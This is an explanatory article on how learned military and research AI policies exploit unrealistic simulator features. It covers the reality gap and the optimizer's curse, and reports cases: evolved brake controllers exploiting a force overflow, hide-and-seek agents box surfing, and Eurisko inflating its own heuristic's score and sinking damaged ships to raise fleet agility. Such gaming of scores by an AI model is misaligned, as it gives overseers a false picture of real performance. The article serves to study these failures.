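# Military AI policies that exploit unrealistic features of their simulators

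## Why a learned policy comes to depend on errors in its simulator

Air combat software usually learns its tactics in a simulator, a program that calculates how aircraft fly, what their sensors detect and when a weapon hits. No simulator matches reality exactly, so software that learns by trial and error can come to win through features that a real fight would not offer, such as an error in the physics, perfect knowledge of where the enemy is, or a scoring rule that no real engagement follows. Roboticists have studied this general problem, called the "reality gap", since the 1990s. It now matters to air forces too, because research on learned air combat has grown quickly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) found 3 works from 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and 48 from 2023.

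### How software learns to dogfight

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which software learns the actions that earn the most reward. In a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight in which two fighter aircraft each try to aim a gun at the other, the program that flies one of the aircraft is the agent. Perhaps ten times a second, the agent receives an observation, such as its own speed and height and the enemy's position and heading, and responds with an action, such as moving the stick or throttle. The simulator then computes where both aircraft will be a tenth of a second later and returns a reward, a number the designers chose as a measure of success. The reward might be +1 for each step in which the enemy is inside the agent's weapons engagement zone (WEZ), the region in front of an aircraft where the simulator counts the enemy as hit, and −1 for each step in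 which the agent is inside the enemy's.

The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is a neural network with many adjustable numbers. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole fight, averaged over many fights:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, either 1 or slightly less, that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a hit ten seconds from now counts for about 37 percent as much as a hit now.

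A new policy flies more or less at random and soon hits the ground. The training program records what the agent observed, what it did and what reward followed, then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward than usual more likely. It repeats this over a very large number of fights. Pierron and Lahire's survey covers only methods in which the agent has no equations of flight and learns from these recorded fights alone. Such an agent's only information about air, gravity and guns comes from the simulator. If one manoeuvre gains speed because the aircraft is diving and another gains speed because of an arithmetic error, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two.

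The agent also needs an opponent. Designers often begin with one that follows a fixed script and then move to self-play, in which the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent then improves as the agent does, and nobody has to write its tactics by hand.

Almost none of this training could happen in the air, because early policies crash and a real gun kill would destroy an aircraft or kill its pilot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for simulating robots in general that also apply here. Simulated machines are safe and cheap, thousands of them can run side by side and faster than real time, and researchers can repeat a trial exactly, which is impossible on real hardware. Training is still slow. Pierron and Lahire cite a team that needed nearly a month to train its basic manoeuvring policies on a machine with 64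 processors and 8 graphics chips. The processors that calculated the flight physics limited the speed. A more realistic simulator would have taken even longer, so designers have a reason to keep the physics and the sensors simple.

### The sim-to-real gap

A policy has one expected return in the simulator, J_sim(π), and another in the real world, J_real(π). The sim-to-real gap is the difference between them:

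gap(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

When the gap is positive, the policy does worse in reality than in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap and take its absolute value. They reserve "reality gap" for differences between the two environments in how things move and what the sensors return. The distinction is useful because a large reality gap need not cause a large loss of performance. A simulator with crude aerodynamics near the stall can still yield a policy that flies well, provided the policy never goes near the stall. Aljalbout and colleagues accordingly regard an exact copy of reality as both unattainable and unnecessary. A small mismatch can also do great damage if the policy learns to fight in a way that depends entirely on it. Training makes that outcome more likely than chance would, for a reason that is not specific to aircraft.

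### Why the best-looking policy is overrated

Suppose engineers have 1,000 trained policies, each of which would win 50 out of 100 real fights. Each policy's simulated score differs from its true score by an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average simulated score across all 1,000 policies is therefore about right.

The engineers, however, do not keep the average policy. They keep the one with the highest simulated score, and since the policies are equally good, that is simply the one with the largest error in its favour. The expected size of the largest of n such errors is s times

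n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, evaluated this integral for samples from 50 to a billion. A fitted formula on the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fills in the value for 1,000. The last column below takes s to be 5 wins per hundred fights.

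| Policies compared | Expected overrating of the best-looking one | Simulated wins per 100 (real wins: 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 58 |
| 500 | 3.04s | 65 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2s | 66 |
| 10,000 | 3.85s | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86s | 74 |

So a simulator that is typically wrong by 5 wins in a hundred produces a champion that looks 16 wins better than it is.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions, where a firm picks the project with the highest estimated value and, on average, finds it is worth less than estimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-step proof, in which A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's and its true value is no higher, so A is overrated by at least as much as B. B's overrating averages zero,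 because the estimates are unbiased and B's identity does not depend on them, so A's overrating must average zero or more.

The figures in the table assume that the policies are equally good and that their errors are independent, and both assumptions make the effect large. If one option really is much better than the rest, its high score mostly reflects its quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, give the figures for three options, which the original had printed too low. The expected overrating is 0.85s when the options are equally good, 0.54s when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07s when they lie three apart. At a spacing of one, though, the choice lands on an inferior option about one time in four, so the error leads to worse performance as well as disappointment. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If a simulator makes every aircraft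 turn slightly too well, all scores rise together and picking the top one adds nothing further to the error. Policies from a single training run resemble one another and share many errors, so 3.2s illustrates how selection works and is not an estimate for any actual aircraft programme.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the argument over to learned control. They treat the physical quantities that a simulator's builder does not know exactly, such as masses, friction and time delays, as random. Call one full set of them ξ, and let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with network settings θ in a world with those quantities. Training in a single simulator finds the best θ for one particular ξ. Then

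E[ max J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ max E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

with both maxima taken over θ and both averages over ξ. The left side is the score that training reports, and the right side is the best that any one policy could truly achieve across all the worlds that might be the real one. The inequality holds because in each simulator the policy tuned to it scores at least as well as the best all-round policy would score there. Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimisation bias. They also show that it does not grow, and normally shrinks, as training averages over more draws of ξ, which is the reasoning behind domain randomisation, the practice of varying a simulator's parameters during training. The bias is more than a bookkeeping error: *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) connects it with policies that transfer less well to the real machine.

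### Errors that training can seek out

Random errors in the calculation are the less serious kind. Comparing a million policies instead of a thousand raises the largest expected error by only about 1.6 standard deviations. The errors also vary without pattern from one policy to the next, so training cannot follow them toward policies that score higher.

Real simulators make systematic errors. A simulator might, for example, leave out the extra drag an aircraft suffers when it flies slightly sideways. A policy that happens to slide a little then keeps a little more speed and earns a little more reward. Each update to the network makes sliding more likely, until the agent does it in every turn. The simulator's overrating of the policy no longer depends on luck or on the number of policies tried, and it grows toward the largest benefit the agent can get from the missing drag. Testing the finished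 policy again in the same simulator does not expose the problem, because the drag is still missing. Self-play does not expose it either, because both copies fly without the drag and learn the same trick. The theorem of Muratore and colleagues gives no bound here, because it assumes that some setting of the simulator's parameters describes the real world, and no setting of mass or friction restores a force that the equations omit.

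Ordinary checks of a simulator can also miss such a flaw. An engineer who compared its output with recorded flights would find good agreement, because human pilots rarely fly sideways. The formal measure of mismatch that Aljalbout and colleagues use has the same limitation, because it averages the error over states and actions that occur in the real environment. A trained policy can spend most of its time in states that the recorded flights barely cover.

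Early evidence came from small robots. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, and evolved controllers in the simulation for avoiding obstacles and for driving towards a lamp. Artificial evolution keeps and mutates the best-scoring controllers in a population. Its mechanics differ from those of RL, but it also selects on simulated score. They ran each task five times under each of three conditions: no random noise on sensors and motors, noise at the level measured on the real robot, and twice that level. They then loaded the controllers into the real Khepera and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the averages were 6.2 without noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For the lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4.

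These marks were awarded by eye, with only five runs per condition, and two individual controllers are more informative than the averages. One, evolved without noise, had learned to circle its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. This worked in simulation because the same situation always produced the same turn. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it wandered off the circuit and, because its controller ignored the sensors on one side, ran into things. The other controller, evolved with doubled noise, headed for the lamp almost perfectly in simulation. When it faced the lamp squarely, both light sensor readings were slightly too low to drive the wheels, and it moved forward only because the exaggerated noise kept pushing them over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

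The failure with too much noise is the more surprising, since a noisier simulator seems harder and therefore safer. Controllers evolved to exploit the excess noise, just as they had evolved to exploit the missing noise. Jakobi and colleagues were still fairly optimistic. Every controller in their project behaved in reality at least somewhat as it had in simulation, and with noise at the measured level several behaved almost identically. They warned that the Khepera robot is unusually easy to simulate. A fighter aircraft facing an opponent is harder to simulate.

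### Three kinds of exploit

An exploit is a behaviour whose advantage depends on an unrealistic feature of the simulator and shrinks or disappears when that feature is corrected. In combat simulators, the feature may be in the physics, the sensors or the rules. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What is unrealistic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics artifact | The simulator computes motion wrongly or leaves out a force | A rounding error adds a little speed at every stick reversal, so the agent waggles its way out of trouble. |
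| Sensor idealisation | The agent receives information that no real sensor would supply | The agent always knows the exact position of an enemy behind it, so no one can surprise it. |
| Rule gap | The simulated engagement permits or scores something that real rules or real combat would not | A collision counts as a draw, so an agent that is losing rams its opponent. |

An artifact is usually a mistake, or an omission whose effect nobody foresaw, whereas an idealisation is a deliberate simplification. Idealisations are very common in air combat simulations. Of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's comparison, 11 model no radar. This is partly because the performance of military radars is classified, so researchers outside government could not model them accurately even with enough computing time.

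Rule gaps get less attention in robotics. Aljalbout and colleagues' formula for expected return uses the same reward function in the simulator and in reality, which is reasonable for a robot arm that must put a peg in a hole. Designers of a combat simulator also decide what counts as a hit, when a fight is over and which manoeuvres are forbidden, and any of those decisions can be unrealistic even if the aerodynamics are accurate. The dispute over head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a tournament of simulated dogfights, is largely about such a rule.

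### Failures and advantages that are not exploits

Reward misspecification, the problem most easily confused with a simulator exploit, occurs when the reward encourages something the designers did not want, even in a perfectly accurate simulator. For example, if an agent is rewarded for each second the enemy is in front of its nose, it may settle in behind the enemy and never fire, because shooting the enemy down would end the reward. Fixing this requires changing the reward, since more accurate aerodynamics would leave the same incentive in place. Misspecified rewards can be hard to distinguish from gaps in the simulator's rules, because simulators often base the reward on the engagement rules. The problem is the reward if the designers would still object to the behaviour in a simulation that perfectly copied a real fight.

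Overfitting to particular opponents also produces agents that win in training and lose elsewhere. An agent trained only against a scripted enemy that always breaks left will learn to aim left. It would do the same in a perfect simulator, and would lose there to an enemy that breaks right. The solution is to train against a wider range of opponents. Self-play provides some of that range, but an agent that has fought only versions of itself may still be unprepared for a human with other habits.

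A machine also has advantages that would carry over to a real cockpit. It can hold an aim point steadily for minutes, respond within a fraction of a second and pull hard turns without greying out. In practice, these are mixed with advantages that exist only in the simulator. An agent that keeps its gun on a turning enemy with superhuman accuracy does so partly through fast, steady control, which it would keep in a real aircraft, and partly through noise-free knowledge of the enemy's position, which it would lose. Watching the fight does not show how much each contributes.

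### Testing a claim of exploitation

Testing whether a policy's advantage depends on an unrealistic feature of its simulator requires naming the feature, correcting it, and seeing whether the advantage survives. The feature has to be specific, such as the agent receiving the enemy's position without error, because every simulation is unrealistic in some way. The correction should change only that feature, and change it for both aircraft. The advantage is the policy's margin against the same opponent, compared before and after the change.

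Evidence of this quality is rare, and the substitutes are weaker. Moving from the simulator to a real aircraft changes the physics, sensors, opponent and safety rules all at once, so a flight test cannot show which change caused a drop in performance. If performance does not drop, the test's restrictions may be part of the reason. An expert who argues that a tactic would fail in war may well be right, but the argument does not show how much of the agent's success came from that tactic.

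Even a clean comparison can mislead, because a policy trained on noise-free positions may fly badly when noise appears merely because it has never met such inputs. It might recover after a little more training. Retraining the agent in the corrected simulator helps to show whether it relied on the flaw. If it returns to the same tactic and wins by the same margin, the tactic never needed the flaw. Jakobi and colleagues came close to the full test with their circling robot. They identified exact repetition as the feature, then moved the controller to a machine that lacked it, and the robot could no longer keep to its circuit. They do not report running the same controller in their own simulator with the measured noise switched on, which would have been a cleaner comparison.

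## An aircraft-landing controller and a hide-and-seek game that exploited physics errors

Researchers have described two cases in some detail in which software came to rely on an error in simulated physics. In the late 1990s, a Swedish engineer evolved a program for braking landing aircraft, and in 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek. Neither was a fielded military system. The braking program ran only in a simulator, and the hide-and-seek agents were basic research into how competition produces new skills.

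### Evolving a brake controller

Robert Feldt, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was studying fault-tolerant software rather than aircraft. One way to make software safer is to run several different programs for the same job and let a majority vote override a mistake in any one of them. This is expensive, and it fails when the programs share mistakes, as programs written by similarly trained people often do. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt had a computer produce the different versions instead. He ends the acknowledgements by strongly opposing any use of the work for "aggressive military applications".

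His test problem was a runway arresting system, in which a landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape. A control program sets the pressure on the drums, adjusting it every 10 metres based on how much cable has run out and how fast the drums are turning. The requirements came from a US Air Force specification. Aircraft could weigh from 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second, and the program did not receive the aircraft's mass.

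The task is hard because the program isn't told the aircraft's mass. Suppose an aircraft arrives at 100 metres per second and slows evenly to a stop in 275 metres, the target distance in Feldt (1998), *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*. It slows at about 18 metres per second squared, or 1.9g, and the limit for the pilot was 2.8g. If the aircraft had the highest energy the system had to absorb, it would weigh about 17,600 kilograms, and stopping it would take an average force of 320 kilonewtons (kN). The same force would slow a 4,000-kilogram aircraft at more than 8g. A good program therefore has to work out the mass from how the drums slow down.

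The fitness score was a penalty, so lower was better and zero was perfect. It covered four requirements: stop the aircraft before the tape ran out at 335 metres, keep the force in the cable below 360 kN, keep the pilot below 2.8g, and keep the force on the hook below what that aircraft's structure could bear. A program that let the aircraft run past 335 metres received 80 percent of the maximum penalty. The other 20 percent depended on how fast the aircraft was still moving at that point, so a program that nearly stopped it received a smaller penalty than one that barely braked. Feldt penalised the other three failures in a similar way and added up the penalties over 25 simulated landings.

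The search used genetic programming, a form of artificial evolution that evolves programs. Each program was a tree of arithmetic operations on quantities such as the drums' speed. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists the settings for a run, which started from 1,000 programs. The system scored them all, drew groups of five at random and took the best of each group as parents. It then made new programs by swapping branches between parents, with some random changes. After 200 rounds it kept the best program. One run involved about five million simulated landings, and an error in the simulator could affect the score in any of them.

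### The force that rolled over to zero

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) later described the exploit. The paper collects first-hand stories of surprising results from researchers who work with artificial evolution, and Feldt is one of its many co-authors. According to the paper, he expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, and they seemed to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. A search for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm found none, so suspicion turned to the simulator. When the hook caught the cable, the force calculation could overflow, meaning that a number too large for its place in memory rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no strain on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and the program earned a perfect score. In reality, applying the enormous forces these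 programs produced would have been about the worst way to stop an aircraft.

Lehman and colleagues give no figures, but an invented example shows how this kind of overflow works. A 16-bit memory cell for whole numbers holds values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0, much as a car's odometer rolls over to zero. Suppose a simulator stores force in such a cell, in units of 10 newtons.

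| True force | Number to store | Number actually stored | Force the simulator reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kN | 30,000 | 30,000 | 300 kN |
| 400 kN | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400 kN, over the cable's limit |
| 655.36 kN | 65,536 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 kN | 70,000 | 4,464 | 45 kN |

A force of 700 kN would slow a 10,000-kilogram aircraft at about 7g, but this simulator would report less than half a g. A program would not need to hit the rollover point exactly, because the stored number is below the cable's limit for 36,000 of the 65,536 possible values. More than half of all very large forces would therefore pass as safe. Evolution could find such a program by chance in its first few rounds, which fits how quickly the suspicious scores appeared.

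Two details of the story do not quite add up. First, Lehman and colleagues call the error a floating-point overflow. Computers use floating-point numbers for fractions and very large values, and in the usual standard a result that is too large becomes "infinity", whereas whole numbers can roll over to zero. The simulator may have converted one kind to the other, but that is a guess. Second, an aircraft with no force on it does not slow down. The score in Feldt's papers heavily penalises any aircraft still moving at 335 metres, so a program could not do well on zero force alone. Either the simulator recorded zero force when it checked for damage while still slowing the aircraft, or the scoring at that time was different.

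Another difference is that Feldt's papers describe a runway, whereas Lehman and colleagues put the cable on an aircraft carrier. Their retelling dates the work to 1997, but Feldt's papers appeared from 1998 onwards, so the overflow may belong to an early stage that he never wrote up. The 1998 journal paper does not mention the overflow, but it warns that the environment used to score the programs must be free of errors because every program depends on it, making it a "single point of failure". The overflow may have prompted this warning, though Feldt does not say so.

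The results also differ. After each of 80 runs, Feldt tested the best program on 10,000 simulated landings. These programs failed 1,299 landings on average, with a range from 392 to 3,609. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concluded that the task had proved too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. If the overflow was real, he had presumably corrected it by then, and the near-perfect scores disappeared with it. The earlier and later scores are roughly the before-and-after comparison that would establish an exploit, but nobody published them together under the same settings. The story rests on one account, given some twenty years later, probably by the person it happened to.

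Such an error would matter outside a research project. Feldt evolved 400 controllers for the 1999 paper, and none of them ever exceeded the cable's force limit. He suggested that a developer could use this result to propose a weaker, cheaper cable. The failure rates make it unlikely that the overflow was still present. Had it been, the simulator would have recorded dangerous forces as safe, and his suggestion would have meant weakening a cable that was already overloaded.

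### Free energy in other simulators

Lehman and colleagues' collection includes several similar physics errors, which they list separately from cases of misspecified scoring. They picked their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so the collection is good evidence that such exploits occur but provides little evidence of how often.

Karl Sims, who evolved swimming and walking creatures built from simulated blocks in the early 1990s, found that some of his swimmers moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. His simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward in small time steps as though speeds and forces stayed constant within each step. For ordinary movement the error is tiny. For a part that swings back and forth on a spring, the simplest form of the method multiplies the energy at every step by

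1 + (ωh)²

where ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second and h is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow swing with ω = 1 gains about 1 percent in a second. A twitch with ω = 20, about three swings a second, gains 4 percent at every step and after one second has some 50 times the energy it started with.

Nick Cheney's soft robots, built from simulated cells, exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a handful of cells. With the longer steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor, using energy that had no physical source. The researchers increased the damping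 on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Because a robot's design affected the simulator's accuracy, selection could make the physics less accurate as well as exploit its errors.

### Riding a box that nobody pushes

These exploits all came from evolution. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) found similar ones with RL and self-play in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Their simulated game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each 240-step game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1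 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

As the teams trained against each other, one side's new tactic repeatedly forced the other side to find an answer.

| What the agents began to do | Total games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | from early in training |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
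| Seekers drag ramps to the shelters and climb in | about 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to stop the seekers for good, since the seekers seemed to have no tool left. After about 270 million more games, seekers began moving a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, riding the box across the floor to the shelter and jumping inside. The delay is not surprising, because each step was useless without the others and the reward came only at the end.

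Agents could ride the box because the simulator let them move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were on the ground. If an agent held the box beneath it, the box came along. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because moving forward requires pushing backward against something, and only the crate is within reach. Pulling the crate forward by hand means pushing it backward with the feet just as hard, so it stays where it is. The simulator lacked that backward push. Requiring agents to touch the floor before applying the force would have prevented the ride.

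Baker and colleagues did not add this rule or change the physics. They reported the behavior, which they called box surfing, as one of six stages in the agents' development. The hiders countered it by learning to lock all the boxes during their preparation time. Teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Small teams often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

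Self-play therefore produced a defence against the exploit, but it did not remove the error. The hiders' final routine included locking the spare boxes, which would waste much of their preparation time if the physics were correct and nobody could ride boxes. An equivalent agent in a combat simulator would give up speed or position to guard against a manoeuvre no real enemy could fly. Baker and colleagues did not train agents with the movement rule corrected, so it is unknown how differently the hiders would have played. The seekers' late gains more clearly depended on the error, because locked ramps had kept them out until they began riding boxes.

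Domain randomisation did not prevent the exploit either. Baker and colleagues randomised the size of the teams, the number and shape of boxes, the starting positions and the walls. All six stages appeared only in versions with randomly placed walls. Without walls the agents reached only two or four stages, so the exploit appeared only in the more varied worlds. The movement rule was the same in every version.

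### Leaving the arena and trapping the seekers

Baker and colleagues briefly mention other exploits. Some hiders ran away from the play area, using boxes as shields, and agents also took advantage of inaccuracies in the physics engine, the software that calculates motion and collisions. Hiders could run away because the game's rules set no boundary. The published version takes 10 points from any agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square. A simpler version also penalises agents for carrying objects out of the play area, which would otherwise be an easy way to deprive opponents of their tools.

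In one variant of the hide-and-seek game, a penalty delayed an unwanted tactic but did not prevent it. Seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number, so the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders instead found the seekers while they were still frozen, pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The rules let hiders move frozen seekers, so the tactic did not depend on a physics error. It took about 70 billion steps of experience to appear when hiders were penalized for coming too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. It took half as long without any penalty and twice as long when the penalty applied throughout the game. In that last case, the hiders stood clear of the walls and pushed the seekers into the corner with a long box.

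### A score too good, and a strange way of moving

Feldt knew that the best possible score was zero and had a fair idea of how hard the problem was, so a near-perfect score in the first few generations was suspicious before anyone examined what the programs were doing.

In hide-and-seek, reward did not reveal when agents were exploiting the physics. Apart from the penalty for leaving the area, whatever the seekers gained the hiders lost, and the balance shifted with every new tactic, whether or not it relied on a physics error. Baker and colleagues consider reward an insufficient measure of progress when agents train against each other. Statistics on object movement were not much better, since box surfing only slightly increased how far boxes moved. The researchers recognised each stage of play by looking at what the agents did, and published videos and traces of each one. They expected this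 kind of inspection to become unmanageable as simulated worlds grow larger.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah, who wanted creatures that jump, scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he found that they were tall poles with heavy tops, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping. The physics was sound, but the score did not measure jumping, and he could not have discovered this from the scores alone.

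Both clues depend on the exploit being large. If an overflow had improved Feldt's programs by a few percent, their scores would have looked like ordinary progress. A small physics error would be just as hard to see on a replay.

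## The Eurisko program and gaps in the rules of a wargame

The brake simulator and the hide-and-seek game got motion or force wrong. A wargame played from a rulebook does not simulate physics, but its rules can still allow things that would not happen in a real battle. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford University, entered a tournament for such a game with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped to design. He won, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Most of what is known about Eurisko's role comes from him. He gave his own account in *EURISKO* (1983), soon after the second win, and *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) added details from interviews with him.

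### The rules that mattered

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest between fleets of imaginary spaceships published by Game Designers' Workshop. Each player spent up to a trillion credits on a fleet of no more than 100 ships. Lenat counted about 50 design choices per ship, with roughly ten options for each, which gives some 10⁵⁰ possible ships, before considering how to combine them. In battle, players decided little beyond which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve and what to shoot at, so the better design usually won.

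Several rules shaped the result:

- **Armour.** Enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, one of the common secondary weapons.
- **Agility.** An agile ship was harder to hit. The ships in Lenat's fleet ranged from 0 to 6 on this scale.
- **Weapon damage.** According to Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard*, a list of corrections to the combat rules, a hit on a ship's weapons destroyed one battery (a group of weapons that fire together), however large or small. If the ship had only one battery of that type left, the hit lowered its strength rating instead.
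- **Crew damage.** A hit cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. A ship with 999 people aboard lost 899 of them, and a ship with 101 lost one.
- **Repair.** Ships in reserve could repair themselves while others held the line. After each round of the tournament, the winner's fleet returned to its original state at no cost.

### Searching with rules of thumb

Lenat typed in 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, kinds of damage and the conduct of a battle, and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet at random, discarded versions that broke the game's rules and simulated a battle between the new fleet and an earlier one. It then compared the two fleets and generated heuristics, or rules of thumb, that would have picked the winner, such as "more armour is better". When several heuristics explained the same result, it built fleets that followed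 one and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving heuristics guided the next round of changes.

Eurisko searched among designs and recorded its findings as explicit rules that a person could read. It was not a reinforcement learner, because it had no policy for choosing actions during a fight and no sum of rewards to maximise. It resembled self-play in that each fleet had to beat earlier versions in a simulator that followed the rulebook exactly.

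Lenat also took part in the search. After about every 12 hours of computing, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. Lenat put the computing time at 1,300 hours, and Johnson reports about 10,000 simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each. The two figures are compatible, since they imply an average of just under 8 minutes per battle, but nobody outside the project checked either.

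Eurisko also exploited its own scoring system. It gave each heuristic a "worth" that rose when the heuristic proved useful, and one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible value. Lenat eventually found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable idea turned up. He fixed this by preventing the program from changing a small part of its code. The problem was reward misspecification, which more realistic battles would not have prevented.

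### Ninety-six ships against twenty

The 1981 fleet is the best-documented part of the story because the game's own magazine published it. Munn, Clark and colleagues reproduce a list of the fleet's ships in *HG Starships*, a 1995 discussion among players.

| Class | Number | Tons | Agility | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Heavily armoured missile ship for the front line |
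| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Tender for the other ships, also armed with missiles |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carries one large gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Carries one giant accelerator, to hit small agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | Nearly impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Small fighter |

Most other entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun, light armour, fairly high agility and many energy weapons. The game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet using a mathematical model. The energy weapons were useless against Eurisko's armour, and each big gun could destroy only about one ship at a time, however cheap that ship was. Eurisko's ships also carried a single laser each, which Lenat says served only to absorb damage that would otherwise have hit something useful.

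In the typical battle Lenat describes, the first exchange of fire reduced the conventional fleet from 20 ships to 15 and Eurisko's from 96 to 81. Eurisko lost three times as many ships, but that was 16 percent of its fleet against 25 percent of the enemy's. The second exchange left 11 conventional ships against 70, and two more exchanges left 1 against 46. Eurisko's loss of 24 ships in the last two exchanges looks too high, since 20 enemy ships had sunk only 15 in the first exchange and 15 had sunk 11 in the second, unless earlier damage contributed to the later losses.

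Eurisko arrived at the Wasp by accident. In one simulated battle, the losing side's only survivor was a tiny, agile lifeboat that the enemy failed to hit round after round. Eurisko turned this into a rule that a fleet should include such a ship, then found the odd, slow design that became the Queller in case an opponent had the same idea. Lenat's opponent in the final also had slow, heavily armoured ships. Lenat pointed out that if Eurisko's side began to lose, it could leave one unhittable Wasp in the line, withdraw everything else for repair and restart the battle, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

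Some details do not match. The prices in the players' list add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, well over the limit. A discount of about a fifth for building many ships to one design would explain the excess, but that is a guess. Lenat writes that Eurisko exploited the crew rule by designing ships that needed 99 people and putting 101 aboard, so that the first hit had no effect. No crew in the list numbers 101, but the list omits the Cisor's crew, and Lenat may have had another design in mind. The title of national champion also needs qualifying, because Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, records three separate tournaments in 1981 with three different winners and no play-off.

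According to Mark Clark, one of the players in the 1995 discussion, the magazine that printed the fleet did not mention a computer. The magazine is therefore evidence that Lenat won with an unusual fleet, but his own account is the only evidence of how Eurisko arrived at it.

### The second tournament and the self-sinking ships

For 1982 the organisers prohibited the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, too late to repeat the previous year's long search. Many of the old designs were illegal or useless, but Lenat says that Eurisko's general heuristics still applied. One was to go almost, but not quite, to the extreme on any design choice. The new fleet won with mostly very fast ships that had no armour.

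The best-known detail of that second win comes from a much later article, *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009). According to the article, the new rules made a fleet's agility one of the measures of success, and Eurisko responded by having any damaged ship sink itself. Each hit on a ship's power plant lowers its agility by one. Suppose ten ships have an agility of 6 and damage reduces one of them to 1. If the rules used the average, the fleet's agility would fall to 5.5, and sinking the damaged ship would bring it back to 6. If they used the slowest ship, sinking it would raise the fleet's agility from 1 to 6. In either case, the fleet would gain agility by destroying a ship that could still fight.

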